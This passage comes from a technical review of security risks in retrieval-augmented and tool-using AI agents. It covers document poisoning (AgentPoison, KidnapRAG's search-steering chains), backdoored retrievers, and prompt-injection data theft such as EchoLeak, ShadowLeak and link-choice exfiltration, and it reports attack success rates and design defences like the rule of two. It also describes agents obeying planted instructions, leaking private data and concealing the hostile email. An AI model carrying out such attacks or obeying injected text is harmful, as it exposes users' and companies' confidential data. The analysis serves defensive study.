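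The experiment gave the attacker other advantages. Each email targeted a known question, and the attacker knew which embedding model the system used. Triggers built for one embedding model didn't always work on another. Those built on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, although those built on OpenAI's model averaged a 74% success rate across the embedding models tested. The retrieval system also used embeddings alone, with no keyword search and no second model to reorder the results.

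The agents could act without the user's approval, so P(allowed | followed) was effectively 1. Without the tool for running code, the credential theft would have failed however often the model obeyed. The study covers only one mailbox, ten questions and two OpenAI models from 2024. Newer models obey injected instructions much less often, which lowers P(followed | retrieved) but not P(retrieved).

### Examples instead of commands

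Planted text can also steer an agent without telling it to do anything. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) studied agents that store solved tasks and retrieve the ones most similar to a new task to use as examples. In their attack, AgentPoison, the attacker adds a few false examples in which a task containing certain trigger words ends in a harmful action. The agent retrieves these examples when a new task contains the trigger words. On other tasks, it retrieves genuine examples and behaves normally.

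Suppose the company assistant learns how to handle tickets from a library of resolved ones. An attacker adds several in which a complaint contains an unusual phrase and the assistant closes it as a duplicate. When a new complaint contains the phrase, the assistant retrieves these tickets and closes the complaint too. A filter that looks for commands would miss the added tickets, because they contain only examples from which the assistant infers the rule.

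Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for hospital records, with 20, 4 and 2 planted examples respectively. They report an average attack success rate above 80%, less than 0.1% of entries poisoned, and less than 1% loss of normal performance. The more detailed results show that the 80% refers to retrieval:

- **Retrieval:** in 81.2% of tasks with the trigger, every example the agent retrieved was poisoned.
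- **Action:** when retrieval succeeded, the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time.
- **Effect:** 62.6% of tasks with the trigger ended in the intended harm, such as a collision.

Normal performance fell by 0.74% on average. Poisoned entries made up less than 0.1% of the driving and question-answering agents' stores, but nearly 0.3% of the hospital agent's (two of about 700).

Multiplying the retrieval and action rates gives about 48%, well below the 62.6% that ended in harm, so some of the harm must have happened in other ways. The agent may have retrieved a mixture of genuine and poisoned examples, or it may have made a mistake. The question-answering agent was wrong on at least a third of its questions even without an attack, so a failed task is weak evidence that the planted examples caused the failure.

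AgentPoison's main limitation is that the task has to contain the trigger. An attacker can include it in a complaint submitted through the public ticket form, but can't make an employee type a strange phrase. Chen and colleagues also used the embedding model's parameters to find their triggers, although many of these worked on other embedding models too. The attack in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* needs neither a trigger in the user's question nor access to parameters. However, the attacker has to guess the question well, whereas AgentPoison can affect a wide range of tasks that contain the trigger.

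The attacker in AgentPoison writes to the store directly. An agent that saves its own records might do this for the attacker.

### When retrieval hides planted text

One could argue that retrieval protects the agent by keeping most of what attackers plant from reaching it. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for this view. It studies attempts to make a shopping assistant recommend a particular product. Some tests gave the altered product description directly to the system's later stages, as earlier studies had done. Others added it to the product index and ran the full pipeline, including a reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved results before the assistant reads the best ones.

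Plain instructions to favour the product succeeded about 44% of the time with direct placement but only about 15% in the full pipeline. About 41% of the descriptions containing these instructions were not retrieved because the added text made them match the shopper's query less well. Those that were retrieved often ranked too low to reach the assistant. Attacks that use a model's gradients to find effective strings of tokens succeeded less than 2% of the time in the full pipeline, though they had also done badly with direct placement.

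Three attacks that used a language model to write more persuasive descriptions did much better, at 40% to 54% in the full pipeline. One of them gained about four percentage points from retrieval because its descriptions repeated the shopper's query. Ranking by relevance hides an irrelevant instruction, but it will promote one that comes with relevant text.

Even plain instructions got past retrieval 59% of the time in this study, whereas Chang and colleagues' plain instructions never did. This is probably because Yin and colleagues altered descriptions of products that already ranked among the top ten, while Chang and colleagues added new documents unrelated to the question. A supplier who edits its own manual has the same advantage as Yin and colleagues, because the manual is already the right document for questions about its machines.

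The attacker also doesn't need an advanced method. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents per question, each simply repeating the question. With a modern embedding model, at least one of the five reached the top ten for every question in two scientific collections. Adding an injected instruction left the rate at 100% in one collection and reduced it to 98.8% in the other. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, the rate for repeated questions fell to around 20% on ArguAna, but Chang and colleagues made success harder by planting only one document and counting only the top five.

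Sung and colleagues also tested attackers who knew only part of the question. For long questions, knowing two random words got a planted document into the top ten results 39.5% of the time, and knowing four did so 89.5% of the time. An attacker who can guess the topic will often guess several of the words. These tests combined keyword search with an older method of comparing meanings, so the rates may differ for current systems.

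Combining search methods can still stop some attacks. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that combining keyword and embedding search blocked every attack of one type, in which the attacker uses gradients to guide the writing of a pair of documents. These attacks exploit how an embedding model represents text, which does not affect keyword search. Adding keyword search offers much less protection against a document that copies the user's words.

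Reranking also helps, but not enough to rely on. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a reranker cut the rate at which poisoned passages reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%. Adding keyword search cut it to 67.3%, and the attack still succeeded 41.5% of the time. Attackers can also tune for the reranker. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports success rates of about 92% for an attack tuned to both the retriever and the reranker, and about 45% when the tuning gave the reranker too little weight. Both studies concern poisoned answers, but a document carrying instructions for an agent would have to pass the same stages.

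An attack can also fail after its document is retrieved. De Stefano and colleagues tested several ways of raising a false document's rank in a question-answering system with 119 questions and about 3,000 unrelated documents. Most of the attacks settled at around 40% success, or up to 60% counting answers that gave both the true and the false version. Attacks failed partly because RAG systems split documents into passages, which can separate the words that match the question from the false claim. Putting the matching words directly before the claim raised the average success rate from 18% to 27%.

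Changing the system's settings made little difference to the attacks' success, but adding genuine documents on the same question reduced it. With six false documents and one genuine one, the system gave the false answer about 60% of the time. With four genuine documents instead of one, this fell to about 45%. The system had no tools, and its models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current agent would follow a planted instruction.

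Retrieval therefore protects an agent best when the planted text is generic, the attacker can't predict what users will ask, and many genuine documents compete for the same places in the search results. A large store of general company policies may come close to meeting these conditions. Retrieval offers less protection when users ask about a particular machine, because the supplier can guess their questions and its manual may be the only relevant document. The company then has to rely on the model to ignore the instruction or on permissions to block the action.

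The protection also covers only what the agent reads through a search, so an instruction sent by email avoids it altogether.

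## How retrieved data leaves the system

Retrieval can also supply the data an attacker wants to steal. If the company assistant reads a hostile email and then searches the document store, the contracts and salary figures it retrieves enter the model's context alongside the attacker's instructions. Any outbound channel can then carry that data to the attacker.

### The confused deputy

The attacker in this example can't access the document store, but the assistant can, so this is another instance of the confused deputy problem. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

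Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system folder that also held the company's billing records. The compiler had permission to write to that folder so that it could save usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write to the folder.

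Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler saved statistics with its own permission and wrote debugging output on the user's behalf, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which permission to use for each write. The code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when they gave the compiler permission to write to the folder. Adding a mail tool to a document assistant can likewise make previously safe code unsafe.

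Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the program to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one. This works because the compiler's code handles the user's file and its own statistics file separately. A language model doesn't reliably keep an employee's request separate from a stranger's email, and its tools run with the employee's access rights whichever it follows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. Rajani, Garg and Rezk connect the problem to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted operations, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

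### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data by prompt injection, a term he coined:

- **Private data:** the agent can read something that the attacker wants.
- **Untrusted content:** text that the attacker controls can reach the model.
- **Outbound communication:** the agent can send information to a place where the attacker can read it.

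If any of the three conditions is missing, an attacker cannot complete this kind of theft. Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets all three, but meeting them shows only that the theft is possible, not how often attacks succeed.

The table shows which conditions different systems meet.

| System | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound communication |
|---|---|---|---|
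| Naive RAG over company documents, with plain-text answers | Yes | If outsiders can add documents | No |
| Agent with web access and no private data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent with a mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agentic RAG with mail or web access | Yes, including the corpus | Yes | Yes |

Retrieval mainly contributes private data, tools contribute outbound communication, and either can bring in untrusted content. Joining the systems in the first two rows brings all three together and creates a path for data theft that neither system had before.

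The agent with a mailbox already meets all three conditions without a corpus. Willison's similar example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code and publish code changes. As in the illustrative count, adding a corpus to such an agent gives an attacker more to steal, but the agent could already leak data without it.

### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

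- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes actions that send no data out, such as closing a ticket. The rule therefore covers unauthorised actions as well as data theft.

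The company assistant could comply by reading only documents and emails from trusted authors, which removes A, or by browsing the web without access to internal documents, which removes B. It could also ask the employee to approve every outgoing message and every change, which controls C.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then switch off outside communication and open internal documents. Meta doesn't allow the agent to switch outside communication back on afterwards, because instructions from a hostile web page could still be in its context alongside the internal documents.

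Meta acknowledges that an agent that follows the rule can still give false answers and that users may approve a warning without thinking. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison quotes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid developers. The researchers replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic used the result to promote its automatic reviewer, which it says would have blocked 89% of these commands. The participants were using a coding tool, so people who approve emails may do better or worse.

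### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak a company's data after a single email. They named it EchoLeak, and its identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack crossed a series of trust boundaries:

1. **An outside email enters the company.** It contained instructions for Copilot that looked like an ordinary business request to the recipient. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions did not catch them.
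2. **Copilot retrieves the email beside internal documents.** This happened when the employee later asked a question that the email matched. The outsider's text and the company's confidential text were now in the same context.
3. **The model writes a reply that contains an image address.** Following the instructions, it put confidential details into the address. A filter that should have removed outside links missed this one.
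4. **The employee's client requests the image.** Chat software often loads images automatically, so it sent the address, with the details inside, without a click. The client accepted images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list passed the request on to the attacker's server.

The employee would have noticed a broken image at most, and the attacker also instructed Copilot not to mention the email. The attack involved two confused deputies. Copilot read internal files with the employee's permissions, and the Teams service used its place on the approved list to contact a server that the client would have blocked.

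GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists two severity scores out of ten for the flaw: 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from NIST, the US standards institute. Both judged that an attacker could exploit it over a network with no account and no action by the user. They disagreed mainly about scope, meaning whether the flaw affects resources under another component's authority. Only Microsoft judged that it does. If NIST had agreed on that point alone, its score would have been 8.6. The rest of the gap comes from Microsoft's view that the flaw also had a small effect on data integrity.

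These scores measure how serious an attack could be, not how often one happened. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw and that its customers were unaffected. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Aim's technology chief agreed there was no evidence of an attack on any customer, although Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk. Microsoft ran the service, so it was in the best position to look for attacks, but outsiders can't check its logs.

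Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system. That wording is too strong for a demonstration by researchers, and similar demonstrations came earlier. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude among the products that could leak data through images. It also describes a February 2024 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a hostile email made Copilot collect private messages and hide their content in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack required the user to click the link.

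Microsoft deployed its fix for EchoLeak in May 2025, but Copilot has had related flaws since. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) records one from March 2026 that could also disclose information through injected instructions. The flaw scored 7.1, required some user action, and had no known exploitation.

### ShadowLeak

In EchoLeak, the client made the outbound request, while in *ShadowLeak*, from the security company Radware, the agent did. Radware studied Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail to let it search their email as well as the web.

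Suppose an employee asks Deep Research to look through the day's email for information about a new colleague. The agent reads a genuine HR message with the colleague's name and address, and then a hostile email with hidden instructions. It follows the instructions and uses its browsing tool to open a web page on the attacker's server, including the name and address in the request.

Radware's first attempts failed. The agent refused some requests and sometimes searched for information about a suspicious address instead of opening it. Radware, which sells protection for agents, reports that after further changes to the email the attack succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but it doesn't give the number of tests. It reported the flaw to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August, so the result describes an older version of the product.

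| | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the outbound request | The employee's chat client | The agent's browsing tool |
| Does the model have to call a tool to send data out? | No | Yes |
| Where the request starts | The employee's device | OpenAI's servers |
| Limits on the destination | Approved domains, one of which relayed the request | No comparable limit, according to Radware |

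Where the request starts affects who can stop it. A company can inspect traffic from its employees' computers, but a request from OpenAI's servers never passes through the company's network. In ShadowLeak, the employee's screen also showed no sign of the request.

### An outbound channel without a tool call

EchoLeak did not depend on an agent's ability to act. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot couldn't send email on its own, and the model only had to write a reply. A fixed pipeline that searched the same mailbox once and displayed its answer in the same client could have leaked data the same way.

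This weakens part of the case that the combined system has strictly more exposure. The illustrative count assumed that naive RAG displays plain text and therefore cannot send data out. If its client loads images, naive RAG has a third effect and nine possible paths instead of six. It then shares two paths with the tool-using agent, so the union contains 9 + 9 − 2 = 16 paths. The combined system still has 20, so the number of new paths falls from six to four. These four run from the corpus and the retriever to an unauthorised action, and from tool output and tool descriptions to the disclosure of corpus text.

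Anyone who excludes the client from naive RAG because it is separate software should also exclude it from agentic RAG. EchoLeak would then be no evidence that combining retrieval with tool-using agents increases exposure.

ShadowLeak supports the claim better. Blocking outside images in the chat client would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would not have stopped an agent from leaking data by opening web pages itself, as in ShadowLeak. The browsing tool therefore adds another path for data to leave, even if the client already leaks.

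The list of tools alone doesn't show every outbound channel. Rehberger also describes messaging programs that fetch a preview of any link in a message, and links that leak data when a user clicks them. In another case, a hostile web page made a ChatGPT plugin change a user's private GitHub repositories to public, so the attacker could download the files without the plugin having to send them.

### An agent that searches only internal documents

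Suppose the company assistant can search only the document store and displays its answers as plain text. A contractor uploads a file with an instruction to reveal salaries, and the assistant follows it. The salaries appear in a reply to the employee who asked the question, so the contractor doesn't see them. If the retriever checks permissions, that employee was already allowed to see them.

The agent has private data and untrusted content but no outbound channel, so it cannot send data to an outsider by this path. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) similarly argues that a model on an isolated network cannot contact an attacker by itself, even if someone has trained it to. Letting the model control an internal search therefore adds no new way for data to leave.

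Retrieved data stays inside the system only if nothing carries the agent's output outside it. If the agent copies its answer into a ticket that a customer can read, the customer can see any retrieved data in that answer. Even a message to the agent's own user can leak data. Willison describes a May 2026 demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. Its emails could contain images from outside servers, so when the user opened one, the request for an image could reveal download links to the user's OneDrive files.

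### Web searches that carry data out

An agent that can also search the web is harder to classify, because web search both retrieves information and sends every query outside the company. A naive pipeline can't leak the corpus this way, because it searches only for what the user typed. But an agent writes its queries from a working memory that may already hold confidential passages, so it can find a client list in an internal search and include it in a web search.

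An attacker can't normally read an agent's search queries, which go to the search provider. To get the data, they need the agent to send it in a request to a server they control. Abi Raghuram demonstrated this in September 2025 with Notion 3.0, a workplace application whose search tool accepted web addresses as well as queries. Hidden instructions in a PDF led the agent to add a client list to a web address on the attacker's server and pass that address to the search tool. Willison suggests that Notion could prevent this by making the tool accept only ordinary queries.

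Anthropic had a stricter rule for Claude's page-fetching tool. Claude could not compose addresses itself and could open only those that the user had typed or its search tool had returned. In July 2026, Ayush Paul found that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. His test site offered separate links for different letters, and Claude spelled out private information through the links it chose. According to Willison, Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

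If an agent makes m requests and chooses each from n addresses that the attacker can tell apart, it can reveal at most

m × log₂ n bits.

If an agent can choose among 26 links, each request reveals up to 4.7 bits, so leaking a ten-letter name takes ten requests and leaking a one-megabyte file takes about 1.7 million. Limiting the addresses an agent can request can therefore protect a large document, but a name or a short password can still leak.

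Meta's rule of two treats this kind of system as a risk. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant has access to private data and reads web pages, so Meta lets it open only URLs from trusted sources, not ones it constructs itself. The source has to be trusted because an attacker can supply the links, as Paul's site did in his attack. An agent with internal search and unrestricted web access meets all three of Willison's conditions, even if its developer describes both tools as read-only.

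### Demonstrations and real victims

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files. By default, the agent could send data only to approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own service for developers. Injected instructions made the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service.

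A list of approved domains limits which servers receive data, but it does not control who can read the data afterwards. EchoLeak exploited this weakness by using a Teams service to relay the request. In a September 2025 case, Noma Security found that Salesforce's Agentforce still approved a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered it and received customer data from the agent.

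Researchers demonstrated all of these cases, and none of the accounts describes theft from a real victim. Matsuoka's evidence scale separates controlled experiments, observations of real systems, and confirmed harm outside the laboratory. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the 2026 cases fit best as observations of real systems, because they exposed flaws in products that people used.

Incident databases don't always make this distinction. *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a flaw Microsoft fixed in August. The entry counts it as an incident because a demonstration indicated "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". Counting such entries would overstate the number of known victims. But some real thefts could go unnoticed, since EchoLeak concealed its source and ShadowLeak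 left nothing on the user's screen.

Recent agents may also be much harder to attack. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent, Claude Code, with the automatic reviewer switched on. In results that Willison quotes from August 2026, none of 720 attempts across 72 injection scenarios succeeded against three current Claude models. Because attempts within a scenario are similar, the number of scenarios matters more than the number of attempts. If the 72 were a random sample, about 4% of scenarios could still be vulnerable. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that the reviewer would stop an agent from installing a malicious package if the project's instructions listed the installation as a normal step before running the tests.

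## What changes when the agent controls the search

The mail and web attacks exploit abilities that an agent adds to retrieval. But an agent may help defend against an older attack, in which a false document leads to a false answer. Naive RAG has to answer from whatever its one search returns, while an agent can search again if something looks doubtful. However, the text an agent has already read shapes its next search, so an attacker can try to steer that search.

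### One poisoned document, four systems

Korn ran the same attacks on naive RAG, agentic RAG and two other designs, all using GPT-5-mini. The test covered 921 factual questions for which the retriever normally finds a correct passage in its top ten results. Korn planted one document with a false answer for each question, so a single search could return at most one poisoned passage among ten, unlike in the PoisonedRAG experiments.

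The planted document came in two versions. The plain version stated the false answer in the style of an encyclopaedia, with nothing added to raise its rank, and naive RAG's retriever returned it for about 61.5% of questions. The optimised version began with the question, followed by text from the rewritten variant of CorruptRAG, which describes the correct answer as out of date. The retriever returned this version for almost every question.

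One of the other two designs, a recursive language model, receives every passage from every Wikipedia article that appears in the top 100 results. That is typically about 2,600 passages rather than ten, and the model writes code to search and compare them. In the other design, MADAM-RAG, ten agents each read one passage and debate the answer.

The two attack columns count only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack.

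| System | Correct without an attack | Optimised document succeeds | Plain document succeeds, when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |
| Multi-agent debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |

Agentic RAG cut the optimised attack's success rate by almost half and the plain attack's by about 70%. Without an attack, it was as accurate as naive RAG, so its resistance did not come from refusing to answer. The debating agents, however, gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even with a clean corpus. Korn's version of the debate design also differs from the original, so its results are a poor guide to debate in general.

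The agent's advantage may be larger than the table suggests. Across all 921 questions, the optimised document succeeded 764 times against naive RAG and 423 times against the agent. But naive RAG gave a plainly wrong answer only 668 times (about 73%), and the agent only 270 times (about 29%). Most of the remaining successes must have been answers that gave both the true and the false version without choosing, which at least gives a reader a reason to check.

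Persuasive wording still had a strong effect on the agent. The optimised document succeeded about 1.7 times as often as the plain one against naive RAG and 2.9 times as often against the agent. Most of that difference remained when Korn compared only questions where the retriever had returned both versions, so it came mainly from what the document claimed rather than its rank.

The agent repeated one of the attack's stock words, such as "outdated", in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for naive RAG. Korn suggests that repeated searching exposes the model to more of the persuasive language. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent tended to describe its search in its answers and so had more opportunities to repeat such words.

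The recursive model did best against the optimised document, but it also read far more genuine text. Its advantage could come from how it compares passages or from having thousands of clean ones, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It was also slower, with a median response time of 79.5 seconds, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for naive RAG.

These results come from one researcher, one model and one set of simple questions. Many of the answers were probably in GPT-5-mini's training data, whereas a company's internal documents wouldn't be. The agents could search but not act. The attacker wrote each document for a known question but did not adapt it to the target system, and Korn expects attackers who do so to succeed more often.

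In all of the results, an attacker can still use the corpus to cause a wrong answer. The lowest attack success rate against the agent is far above 1%, even if that is the minimum for counting a path as open. The results are therefore consistent with the premise that combining retrieval and tools closes no old path, although this path became much less reliable for the attacker.

### Why another search may help

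Suppose an employee asks the company assistant which oil a machine needs. A contractor has planted a page that names the wrong oil and says older manuals are out of date. Naive RAG gives the model this page and nine others, and the model has to choose between them. An agent could notice the disagreement and search for the machine's service history or the manufacturer's latest bulletin. The planted page matches the original question, so it may rank lower in these searches, and every genuine page they return is further evidence against it.

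This would fit the earlier finding that poisoning succeeds less often when the retriever returns more correct passages. Korn describes this as a kind of implicit majority vote among sources. But the experiment doesn't show that the extra searches caused the agent's better results. The agent also works in several steps, which may give the model more chances to notice a conflict even if it finds nothing new.

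Another search can help only if the corpus contains another passage that answers the question. Korn chose questions with a correct passage in the corpus, and Wikipedia often covers the same fact in several articles. If only one page gives the canteen's closing time and an attacker changes it, the assistant can search ten times and find the same wrong answer.

The sources also have to be independent. If Bob copies Eve's false sales figures into his own document, as in the earlier example, a second search may make an agent that treats agreement between documents as evidence more confident in the wrong answer.

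### Search agents on the open web

In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search the web, where neither the developer nor the user controls the corpus. They wrote 300 test cases, each with a harmless question and one unreliable page. The pages covered five risks: false information, injected instructions, advertising, bias and harmful advice. They added each page to real Google results and checked whether the final answer showed the intended harm.

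They ran 17 models with up to three kinds of software around them:

- **Fixed workflow:** the software searches once for the user's exact question and gives the results to the model, much like naive RAG.
- **Tool calling:** the model decides whether to search and what for, up to three times.
- **Deep research:** the software breaks the question into parts and runs up to three rounds of searches, with a review after each round.

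The table gives the attack success rates for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Risk | Fixed workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five risks | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| False information | 96.7% | 90.6% | 77.2% |
| Injected instructions | 88.9% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Across all 17 models, the average success rate fell from 63.1% with the fixed workflow to 49.3% with tool calling. The deep research average was 38.9%, but it covers only five models, so it isn't directly comparable. The choice of model mattered more than the software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling had the lowest rate of any combination, at 4.6%.

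The drop from 90.5% to 57.4% was very uneven across risks. With GPT-4.1-mini, deep research stopped nearly all injected instructions, but false information still succeeded in more than three-quarters of cases. An instruction to insert some text has little to do with the question, so it may get lost as the system reviews and combines its results. A false claim about the subject resembles the material a research report is supposed to include.

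Dong and colleagues also varied the number of searches, which gives better evidence on whether searching itself helps. When GPT-4.1-mini could decide when to stop, raising its limit from three searches to nine left the success rate at about 74%. When the software forced it to use its whole allowance, the rates were much lower:

| Tool calling with GPT-4.1-mini | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
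|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides when to stop | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Software requires every search | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |

When forced to run nine searches, simple tool calling also did better than deep research, at 36.7% against 46.2%. An agent that can search again is therefore not much safer if it seldom does. The protection seems to come from the additional searches, so a fixed pipeline that always ran nine might get much of the same benefit.

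However, the test favours repeated searching. The unreliable page appeared only in the first search, and later searches returned only ordinary results. The researchers chose this design to give agents a fair chance to recover. In a company's document store, a planted page that matches the topic could come back in every search.

The test also pushes the rates up by including only cases in which the unreliable page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. The rates therefore describe difficult cases, not ordinary web searches. The tested models date from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

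On the real web, more searches also mean more chances to meet a bad page. Dong and colleagues separately used a model to classify 8,933 top search results and found that 4.3% probably came from content farms, sites that publish large amounts of poor material to attract visitors. If each result had an independent 4.3% chance of being from one, the five results from one search would include at least one such page about 20% of the time, and the 45 results from nine searches about 86% of the time. Whether the extra searches help then depends on whether the good pages outweigh the bad ones.

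### Steering the next search

An agent recovers from a bad document by returning to the user's question. *KidnapRAG*, a July 2026 paper, describes an attack designed to prevent this. The attacker uses the first document to change what the agent looks for next, rather than putting the false answer in it.

The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker asks the system a question and notes the searches it makes, which some products show to their users.
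2. The attacker publishes documents that match those searches and claim that the agent has to look up something else before it can answer.
3. The new subject is one the attacker has invented, so only the attacker's documents match it. Each document the agent finds points to another search.
4. The last document tells the agent what to answer.

In the oil example, the planted page might claim that the right oil depends on a service code, which the assistant has to look up. The code doesn't exist, so no genuine document mentions it, and the assistant's next search returns only the contractor's files.

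Competition from genuine documents usually makes planted documents harder to retrieve. This attack avoids much of that competition because only the first planted document has to face it. The agent then uses text the attacker supplied to write a query for which no genuine documents compete.

The researchers tested the attack on two agent frameworks. ReAct alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, and WebThinker is designed for models trained to reason at length. The attacker tried to make the agent give one fixed harmful answer whatever the user asked. The table compares the attack with PoisonedRAG and with a simple prompt injection that combines several known techniques. HotpotQA and MuSiQue are sets of questions that need facts from more than one document.

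| Agent | Questions | KidnapRAG | Simple injection | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with Llama-3.3-70B | HotpotQA | 64% | 3% | 8% |
| ReAct with Llama-3.3-70B | MuSiQue | 78% | 2% | 4% |
| ReAct with Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 39% | 30% | 8% |
| ReAct with Qwen2.5-32B | MuSiQue | 66% | 46% | 10% |
| WebThinker with QwQ-32B | HotpotQA | 51% | 0% | 4% |
| WebThinker with QwQ-32B | MuSiQue | 57% | 4% | 5% |

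The attack also damaged answers even when it didn't produce the attacker's text. With Llama-3.3-70B on MuSiQue, the share of correct answers fell from 38% to 1%.

The comparison with PoisonedRAG exaggerates the difference between the methods. KidnapRAG is a form of indirect prompt injection because its documents contain instructions to the agent, while PoisonedRAG relies on false claims. A false claim works best when it plausibly answers the question, and one fixed harmful sentence does not plausibly answer most questions.

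The simple injection is a fairer comparison for KidnapRAG. On Qwen2.5-32B it did much better than PoisonedRAG, reaching 30% to 46% across three question sets. KidnapRAG still beat it there, at 39% to 66%, but by much less than on Llama. A company that tested its agent only with false claims would miss both attacks.

The table also shows only the best result for each model, because *KidnapRAG* tested chains of different lengths and reported the most successful one. On HotpotQA, the success rate ranged across lengths from 46% to 64% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 19% to 51% for QwQ-32B. Longer chains often worked better, but not always. An attacker who couldn't test the target first might choose a less effective length.

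The sequence itself seems to matter. When the researchers put the same material into a single document, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 51% to 6% for QwQ-32B and from 39% to 12% for Qwen2.5-32B. When they removed only the final document, the attacker's answer never appeared, but diverting the search still reduced Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy to 24%, compared with 68% without an attack.

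The attack still worked when the attacker could not see the agent's searches, but its success rate against QwQ-32B fell from 46–57% to 30–38%. Hiding the agent's reasoning from users would therefore make the attack harder but would not prevent it.

The experiment assumed the search system would index the attacker's documents, and the attacker planted five for each search. Someone who can add only one file to a company's store would have much more trouble. The experiment also used open models from 2024 and early 2025. A newer model would be more likely to ignore the first document, in which case it would never reach the rest.

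*KidnapRAG* shows an attack route that naive RAG lacks, but it didn't test naive RAG, so its results can't show that agents are easier to attack overall. Naive RAG searches only for the user's own words, so it will never search for an invented service code, whatever the first retrieved document says. An agent that controls its searches can be attacked this way because retrieved text can influence its next query. A pipeline such as IRCoT also builds its next query from what it has retrieved, so it could be open to the same attack even though its designer fixed the steps.

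In the illustrative count of attack paths, this attack still belongs to the old pair "corpus to wrong answer". A more detailed count would treat it as a new path because it passes through a query the attacker influenced. Combining retrieval with an agent can therefore make one path in a pair less reliable while opening another in the same pair.

### A compromised retriever

Searching again also fails if the fault is in the retriever. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, September 2026) studies an attacker who supplies a company with a retriever that has a hidden trigger. The company runs the retriever with its own agent on its own clean documents, and the attacker never adds or changes a document.

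Earlier attacks of this kind only have to influence one search. Against an agent, the retriever has to keep returning misleading results as the agent's queries change. In the system that Xu and colleagues tested, each search includes the user's original question and the agent's new query, so a trigger word in the question reaches the retriever every time.

Xu and colleagues used "author", "how" and a pair of symbols as triggers, and trained the retriever to return irrelevant passages whenever a trigger appeared. They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The score changed by less than two points on questions without a trigger, but fell by 19 to 31 points on questions with one.

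Because "how" and "author" are common words, users can set off the attack by accident. On 90 ordinary questions that already contained "author", the score was 14 to 35 points lower than with a clean retriever.

In another version, the attacker chose one genuine document, an article about Pavia Cathedral, and trained the retriever to return it whenever the trigger appeared. The article was among the top three results in every search for at least 99.8% of triggered questions. With one of the retrievers on HotpotQA, the agent's average number of searches rose from 2.2 to 3.0, but its F1 score fell from 57 to 28. The extra searches didn't help because they went through the same compromised retriever.

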